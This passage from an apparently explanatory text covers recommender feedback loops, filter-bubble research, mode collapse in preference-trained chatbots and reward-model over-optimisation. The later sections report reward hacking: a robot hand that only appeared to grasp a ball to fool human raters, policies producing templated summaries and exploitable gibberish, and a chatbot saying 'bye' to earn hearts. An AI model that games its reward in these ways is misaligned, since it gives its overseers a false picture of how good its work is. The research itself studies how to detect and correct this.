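In the example, the user's tastes stay fixed and only the service's estimates go wrong. Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind studied a loop in which exposure also changes the user's interests. They call this change an "echo chamber" and the narrow selection that the system shows a "filter bubble". Whether a system can learn to cause such changes to increase its own reward is a separate problem.

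In their simulation a number μ describes the user's interest in an item, and the chance of a click is σ(μ), the same S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability of a thumbs-up. After a click μ rises by a small amount δ, and after a showing without a click it falls by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

δ · (2σ(μ) − 1)

At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, and interest rises by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. So mild interest tends to grow into strong interest, and mild dislike into strong dislike, as long as the item keeps appearing.

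Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They proved that this is certain to happen under two fairly general conditions: each step has a limited size, and the average step points outwards by at least some fixed amount whenever interest is very high or very low. Interest then tends to plus or minus infinity. A weaker theorem requires only that interest always has some chance of moving further out. Under that condition, interest eventually passes any bound but may come back.

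The stronger condition fails when reactions are self-correcting, as when someone gets tired of a song after playing it often. The simulation includes such items, because it draws δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and a negative δ means a click lowers interest. Jiang and colleagues apply the stronger theorem to every item, but it covers only those with a positive δ. For the others, the average step is back towards zero.

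In the simulation, the system showed five of 100 items at a time. They compared five ways of choosing those items, then let the pool grow.

| How the system chooses | Speed of drift with 100 items | With a growing pool |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the largest δ | Fastest | Drift continues |
| Items with the highest true interest | Second | Drift continues |
| Thompson sampling | Third | Stops if growth is linear |
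| UCB | Fourth | Almost stops with square-root growth |
| At random | Slowest | Stops with square-root growth |

Every system except the random one soon concentrated on about five items. The system in the second row, which had perfect information about the user's current interests, caused faster drift than the two methods that had to learn from clicks. Better prediction therefore does not protect against this loop and can speed it up. A little random noise also made the drift worse, because it helped the perfectly informed system find items that drew stronger reactions from the user. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

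Even random choice doesn't prevent drift in a fixed pool, since every item keeps coming back. A growing pool helps because the system can then limit how often it shows each item. If it fills five slots per round and shows no item more than ten times, it needs at least one new item every two rounds. Over the experiment's 10,000 rounds, square-root growth took the pool from 100 items to 600, and linear growth took it to 50,100. A video site can add videos at such a rate, but the items in the model can also stand for whole categories, and no site can keep adding new categories indefinitely.

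### Users who become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found narrowing in a simulation where users' tastes never changed. The 100 simulated users had preferences along 20 dimensions, and each item had a fixed value for each user. Each user consumed one item per round. Users knew nearly all of an item's value in advance, but the simulation multiplied this known value by rank^(−0.8) to account for the item's position in the list. A user therefore picked the tenth item over the first only if its known value was more than 6.3 times as high.

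The researchers compared recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, a method that infers hidden taste dimensions from past behaviour. They paired each user with the one the system considered most similar and measured how much the two users' histories overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both histories divided by the number in at least one. Two people who have each consumed 90 items, 30 of them in common, have an overlap of 30/150, or 0.2. Similar people should have some overlap, so the baseline was the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values.

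When the systems trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round on data that their own recommendations had influenced, overlap kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Overlap also grew between users paired at random, most of all under the popularity system. Users who got less value than they would have under the ideal system generally had more excess overlap, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lost the most.

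These results qualify the case for a growing pool of items. Chaney and colleagues added ten new items in every round and let no user consume an item twice, so no single item could hold a user's attention for long. Behaviour still became more uniform, because the systems treated users as more alike than they were. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced this effect and increased value to users. The researchers left a full study of weighting to later work.

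Another common proposal is a diversity term, a bonus for items unlike those a user has recently seen. Neither simulation tested one. A system that explores mostly drops a topic after enough votes against it, whereas a fixed diversity bonus keeps bringing the topic back. This guarantees variety but lowers approval when a user's tastes really are narrow.

Both simulations model clicks or consumption rather than ratings. A loop driven by votes works the same way, as topics A and B show. But far fewer people vote than click, so one early downvote can shape a system's estimate for much longer.

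### Measuring the filter bubble

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and developed the argument in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Online services work out what people like, give them content to match, and keep adjusting it. Pariser feared that people would stop meeting unfamiliar ideas and opposing views without noticing, since they don't see what the filter removes. In one of his examples, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution, and only one got prominent links about it. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried a similar test with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences. Both tests were too small to be conclusive.

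The filter bubble claim has three parts, which can be true or false separately. A service might narrow what people see, it might do so more than people would if they chose for themselves, and the narrowing might change their opinions.

MovieLens, a film site that bases its recommendations on star ratings, offers some of the best evidence on a loop driven by explicit feedback. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) found that the films recommended to its users became slightly less diverse over time, as did the films those users rated. But the narrowing was weaker among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them, so some of it seems to come from people's own habits. However, users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

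Recommendations can also give people more in common. *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) found that personalised music recommendations increased the overlap between listeners. This is closer to the simulation by Chaney and colleagues than to Pariser's picture of separate worlds.

Studies of news reading suggest that users' own choices play a large role in what they see. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) analysed the browsing of 50,000 regular news readers in the United States. Articles reached through search and social media were associated with larger political differences between readers, but also with more exposure to the side each reader liked less. Most reading came from direct visits to familiar news sites, with no recommender involved. Three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing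 and Adamic, concluded in 2015 that individual choice limited exposure to opposing views on the site more than its ranking algorithm did.

Experiments can separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices by changing the feeds of randomly selected people. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and on Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. In a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on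 any of eight preregistered attitude measures, although like-minded sources had supplied most of what people saw.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations to create filter bubbles. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had small effects on opinions about policy. The exposure was short, so these experiments can't rule out changes that build up over years.

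*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching users the other way had no comparable effect. The likely reason is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Users' apparent choices may therefore reflect earlier recommendations, and an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the one at Meta did, would miss that influence.

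The kind of content people see may also matter more than its variety. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered X feeds for ten days so that participants saw more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Breaking up a bubble also does not reliably reduce polarisation. During Argentina's 2019 presidential debate, researchers asked some Twitter users to stay off the site and others to interact with people of opposing views. Both measures increased polarisation among users with politically segregated networks, according to results published in 2026.

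There is therefore only weak evidence that recommenders generally isolate and polarise people, but fairly good evidence that a feed algorithm can change what people see and whom they follow. Most of this evidence concerns feeds that combine clicks, viewing time, likes and other signals, so it is little help in judging the effect of votes alone.

### YouTube's dislike button

The Mozilla Foundation's *Does this button work?* (September 2022) tested how much some explicit signals change YouTube's recommendations. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested" message, a "don't recommend channel" message, a request to remove the video from the watch history or, in a control group, nothing. Because people in all these groups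 could press the same button, the comparison isolates the effect of the message.

The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and had 22,722 participants, as Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports, but only 6,147 of them rejected a video. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it closely resembled one that the user had rejected. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of rejected and recommended videos, and a machine learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest. In the pairs that the assistants judged, the four messages prevented the following shares of bad recommendations:

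| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The percentages in the table are relative reductions in a problem that was already rare. About 2.3% of recommendations in the control group resembled a given rejected video, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If the percentages held for all recommendations, a dislike would lower the number of similar videos from 23 per thousand to about 20, and "don't recommend channel" would lower it to about 13. They may not hold, because the assistants mostly judged pairs selected to include many likely matches. The participants had also volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, and Tubefilter (2022) points out that Mozilla's browser, Firefox, competes with Chrome, which is made by YouTube's owner,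 Google.

YouTube replied that Mozilla had not taken into account how its systems work. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. YouTube also said that its own surveys found users generally satisfied with their recommendations. The example with topics A and B gives the echo chamber argument some support, since a service that dropped a subject after one dislike would make the mistake that exploration is meant to prevent. Mozilla also concedes in its methodology that one rejection needn't rule out everything on a topic.

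The argument doesn't apply to the clearest instruction in the study, which was asking YouTube not to recommend a channel. After users did this, the share of recommendations from that channel fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. Some of these users may have returned to the channel on their own, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

Part of the dispute is about what a dislike means. A user may intend it as a request, but a recommender uses it as one piece of evidence about what the user will enjoy, alongside clicks, watch time and survey answers, which can outweigh it. Mozilla's results are what one would expect if behaviour mainly drives the loop and explicit feedback makes small corrections. They can't show how YouTube weighs the signals, because the company doesn't publish that.

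### Why chatbots give the same answer

A chatbot's answers can also narrow, even though it has no fixed catalogue. Researchers call this mode collapse when a model that could give many good answers keeps giving nearly the same one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an analysis that traces much of the loss of diversity to preference training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, preserved diversity, and DPO then reduced it. After DPO, repeated samples all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Such uniformity is welcome on those questions if the answer is right, but it is harder to defend in jokes, stories or advice.

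Preference training isn't the only cause. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' output can also be more varied than the human text it should match. In those experiments, supervised fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much diversity.

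The mathematics of the KL penalty explains part of the narrowing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a case in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. If training simply maximises reward, the model gives the majority's answer every time. The usual penalty prevents this extreme but doesn't reproduce the 51-to-49 split either, because it ties the result to the starting model. For two answers and β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer with probability

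p₀q / (p₀q + (1 − p₀)(1 − q))

where p₀ is the first answer's share in the starting model and q is the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of people would rather hear "coffee" than "tea" when they ask for a drink. If the starting model suggests both equally often, the trained model says "coffee" 60% of the time. If it started at 10%, the result is 14%, and if it started at 1%, the result is 1.5%. Here the answer that most people prefer almost disappears, even though the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where one answer's share goes to practically zero, preference collapse.

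They found such lopsided starting points to be common. In pairs of answers sampled from Llama-2-7B, one answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Differences in length are a likely reason. A language model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so twenty extra fragments at 50% each make a text about a million times less probable. The finding is also limited evidence about opinions, because an exact wording can be very rare even when the model often expresses the same idea in other words.

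Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward for variety. The model maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x). The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which under the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a share that matches people's preferences. This formula no longer includes the starting model, which also kept the policy's text readable. In practice, they therefore apply the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest.

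The method reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, measured as KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long, and their entropy, a standard measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. It isn't obvious that a chatbot should copy the split in people's preferences. That seems reasonable for drinks but wrong for a factual question on which 49% of people prefer a mistaken answer.

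Raters add a push of their own towards the familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favour text that a base model, trained only to predict text, considers likely, even between answers that are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. Its effect follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose the learned reward is an answer's usefulness u plus a bonus for typical text, w · log π₀(y | x). The optimum is then

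π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + w/β) · exp(u(x, y) / β)

If the starting model tells two equally funny jokes 60% and 40% of the time, those shares stay the same without the bonus. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so the odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 11:1 and the model tells the more typical joke 92% of the time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the reward model has correctly learned what raters like.

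One response is to change the request. In Verbalized Sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user or developer asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This needs no training, but someone who just asks for a joke still gets the usual one. Other methods change what the model learns. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid answers, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise directly, much like a diversity term in a recommender.

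This narrowing can become a feedback loop when a company trains on votes from its own users. In the wine-stain example, with β = 0.5, the terse answer would get 5,000 of every 10,000 votes at first, about 1,200 after one round of training and about 190 after two. If the terse answer later improved, or users' tastes changed, the company would have much less evidence of the change. An answer the model no longer gives receives no votes, as with topic B.

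### Reward models for one person

A reward model trained on a single user's feedback avoids pooling the votes of people who disagree, but it could create a filter bubble around that user. Suppose two equally large groups of users ask about a disputed policy, and everyone approves of 80% of answers that favour their own side and 60% of answers that favour the other. Pooled votes give both kinds of answer 70% approval, so training leaves them equally common. With separate reward models, each user's approval rates stay at 80% and 60%, the same as for the two wine-stain answers, and training has the same effect. At β = 0.5, the share of answers a user sees that favour the other side drops from 50% to 12% after one round and to 2% after two.

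This arithmetic shows how the loop could work, but it assumes that a user's feedback rewards agreement. Much personalisation instead concerns the form of answers. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses written corrections such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". It compares a model's internal activations for its first reply with those for the revised reply, averages the differences over a user's conversations, and adds the result when the model answers a new question. It has no separate reward model, but it also turns one person's feedback into a lasting change in the answers that person gets.

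In a test with 40 simulated users, another language model judged which answers each user would prefer. On Qwen3-8B, the best version raised the Elo rating, a score computed from such comparisons, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. The gains carried over to new topics, which makes the method more useful but also means that a preference picked up in one conversation can affect answers about something else. Wang and colleagues tested whether the learned direction was specific to the user and had the intended effect, but not whether the answers each user received became less varied, or what happens when feedback on the personalised answers is used in the next round of adjustment.

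The loop could also be weaker in chatbots than in feeds, because a chatbot's user usually chooses the subject by asking a question, while a feed determines both the subject and the content. But personalisation can still change which facts an answer emphasises and how much doubt it expresses, even if the user is free to ask about anything. Many studies of recommenders count the topics a person sees, which would miss that kind of narrowing.

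## Over-optimised reward models, 2017 to 2022

A reward model would still contain errors even if every user voted and the service explored every kind of output, and strong optimisation would exploit those errors. Researchers ran into this problem soon after they began replacing hand-written rewards with learned ones.

### Learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning needs a number that measures how well the system performs. A video game supplies a score, but for most tasks an engineer has to write a formula, and a slightly wrong formula can reward the wrong behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a neural network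 that assigned a reward to each moment, so that the clips' total rewards predicted people's choices. The system trained on the network's current estimates while people kept comparing new clips.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. One robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip and got a less elegant flip.

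The same post describes a failure in training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from video, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The reward model had correctly learned what people approved of, but the people had misjudged the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

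A failure in the Atari game Pong had a different cause. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. Some players avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally. The comparisons contained no mistakes, because in these runs the researchers generated them from the game's real score. But the reward model had no feedback on the situations the players reached later. As DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains, the model had to estimate the rewards for those situations and could set them too high.

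### Summaries that people liked less

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the released data set has 64,832 comparisons. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a reward learned from such comparisons beat the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries did so 43% of the time.

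The researchers then tested how far optimisation could go by training policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with the human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

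In one post, a 28-year-old man said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for change. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template. The policy had learned a style of text that earned a high reward for nearly any post.

Hand-written measures had the same problem. ROUGE, a standard formula, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards.

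### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this rise and fall precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a second reward model. They took a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

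They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check the results. One method was best-of-n sampling, and the other was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence. Best-of-n has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If an answer scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers, best-of-n makes that answer n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, so its unit is the nat.

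The table shows results for one prompt from the experiment, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
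| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score keeps rising while the gold score moves up and down. The scores form a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the average gold reward relative to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results well:

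best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The table uses the best-of-n law with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (approximate) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
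| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). In this example, the best of 22,000 samples is no better than the best of six. The proxy score would still be rising, so a company that tracked only that score would see steady improvement.

Under the reinforcement learning law, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually than under best-of-n. It returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-n.

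Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, not from theory. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. They chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold reward nor the proxy reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that human labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good when their average rewards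 were equal.

The experiments also cast some doubt on the KL penalty as a safeguard. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Bigger reward models and more data

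Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as the models grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit came from a lower β. If a larger model lowered β in the worked example from 0.25 to 0.2 without changing α, the peak would rise from 1.0 to 1.25 and move from the best of 147 samples to the best of about 1,400.

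More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but the constants followed no such clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

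Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though only two sizes were compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Why quality falls

Part of the explanation is the way selection treats random errors. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then only 1.5 points above average in quality, because high scores reflect lucky errors as much as good answers. In general, the expected quality is the score's distance above average multiplied by

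variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the noise in the score is well-behaved, quality rises less than the score does, but it still rises. Such noise alone cannot explain an actual fall in quality.

Rare, large errors in a reward model are enough to cause over-optimisation. Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one a score of 10, whatever its quality. This model would look nearly perfect in a test on ordinary answers. The highest-scoring of 10 samples has an average quality of 1.52, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one faulty score is 63%, and average quality drops to 1.19. With 10,000, average quality is practically zero, because the highest-scoring answer is almost always one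 with a faulty score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to the policy's answers becoming less like those in the reward model's training data as optimisation continues. Patterns that held in that data then stop holding. The researchers expect this effect to account for most of β, and ordinary noise to lower α.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such errors persist in recent reward models. One model at the top of a public ranking gave random gibberish low scores but scored gibberish found by optimisation above GPT-5's answers.

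### Length and other misleading features

Length is the standard example of a feature that reward models overvalue. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Even if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the policy could write answers longer than those for which that was true. Gao and colleagues mention seeing policies that gave very long answers when short ones would have been better.

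Stiennon and colleagues measured this bias by asking people to make small improvements to existing summaries. When the edits made a summary longer, their largest reward model and other labellers both preferred the new version 89% of the time. When the edits made it shorter, the labellers preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (the paper also gives 63%). Statistically correcting for length reduced the preference for summaries from their feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters over human-written ones by about five percentage points, to around 65%, so most of the model's advantage did not come from length.

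Another test added the question "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the summary with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 26%. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so good summaries in the training data probably often ended with a question. The over-optimised summaries, which came from training against a small reward model, also tended to end in pleas for help.

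Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). Reward misidentification means that a learned reward predicts people's choices well but for the wrong reasons. In their simulated control tasks, some reward models made almost no errors on held-out comparisons, yet policies trained on them performed badly. Noisy preferences, missing information about the state of the environment, and irrelevant features that correlated with the preferred behaviour all made the problem worse. Optimising a misidentified reward moved the policy away from the training data and towards behaviour with high predicted reward but low true reward.

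More comparisons of the same kind may not correct the mistake, because the misleading feature predicts those choices too. The reward model needs examples that have the feature without the quality, or the quality without the feature, such as long, empty answers next to short, good ones. User votes can also contain misleading features. People often gave hearts at the end of a chat, and Meta's chatbot, which was trained on those hearts, began to say "bye" more often.

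### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO that train directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning law fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one law to the other. Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies were exploiting other features too.

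Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled the gap that the earlier work had left on the amount of data. They argue that, for M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If the qualities of those answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the quality of the best one grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The data therefore can't support further gains beyond a certain K. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

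Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close for the experiment to distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upward, so the threshold near 2,000 in the earlier study may have been specific to that study's models. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.

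Neither study of reward-model scaling used people as the final judge. Stiennon and colleagues did, and saw the same rise and fall, but only for summaries and with far fewer measurements. A gold model also makes errors. In the riddle experiment, it scored the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge.

A larger limitation is that a synthetic experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that it does not measure the gap between those labels and what people want, and give the robot hand as an example. If all raters mistook hovering for grasping, a gold model trained on their judgements would make the same mistake. The gold reward would then keep rising as the hand got better at appearing to grasp, and the experiment would record no over-optimisation.

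## Detecting and correcting reward hacking, 2020 to 2026

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. Most remedies developed since 2020 target a reward model that predicts people's judgements inaccurately, or a policy that produces answers unlike the ones people judged. But when the robot hand only appeared to grasp the ball, the judgements themselves were wrong, and a remedy that makes the reward model's predictions more accurate can do nothing about that.

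### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the oldest of these remedies in regular use. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually subtract it answer by answer, so the optimiser works with

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The penalty subtracts 2.3β from the reward for an answer that training has made ten times as likely. It is the same whether the answer is better or merely overrated, so it limits real improvements along with errors.

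Suppose the starting policy gives a good answer and a mediocre one about equally often, and nonsense once in 1,000 times. The good answer has a reward of 1 and the mediocre one 0. The nonsense is worth 0 too, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 10. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these shares:

| β | Good answer | Nonsense | Good answer if the model had no such error |
|---|---|---|---|
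| 5 | 55% | 0.7% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 2% | 58% |
| 2 | 56% | 10% | 62% |
| 1 | 6% | 92% | 73% |

With a strong penalty, the policy rarely produces nonsense but improves little. The best setting here is near 3, where the policy still misses most of the gain that a sound reward model would have allowed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, not to the reward model's training data. People often judged answers from other models, so a policy can stay close to where it began and still produce answers unlike those in that data. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. This keeps training stable, but many small updates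 can still add up to a large change in the policy.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like ending training early. To stop at the right time, a company has to know when quality peaks. The classic warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising while human judgement, measured on comparisons kept out of training, stays flat or falls. Such checks take a lot of labour. With 400 comparisons at each checkpoint, a fall in the policy's win rate from 60% to 55% is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,600 comparisons at each checkpoint, the same fall is nearly three standard errors.

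A second reward model is a cheaper way to monitor for reward hacking. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimised a policy against one and measured it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this method can understate the problem because both models share the same pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Their own experiments used two automatic judges, a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the models under test and a language model not trained on those preferences. The language model detected more reward hacking.

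### Collecting fresh labels

A company can also keep collecting labels on its current policy's answers. In the example above, 2,000 labelled answers from the starting policy would include about two nonsense answers, too few to teach a reward model much. If optimisation raised the share of nonsense to 10%, the next 2,000 labels would include about 200. Optimisation makes the reward model's errors common enough to correct. The Pong players that repeated the same rally show what can happen without new labels, since Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for those runs at the start.

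The weakness is that an error has to become common before the labels reveal it. With user votes, this means many users see bad answers first. If users vote on 0.6% of answers, as they did in Cider Chat, it takes about 330,000 answers to get 2,000 votes, and some 33,000 of those answers would be nonsense. The retrained reward model will also have its own errors, which the policy can exploit.

### Several reward models in place of one

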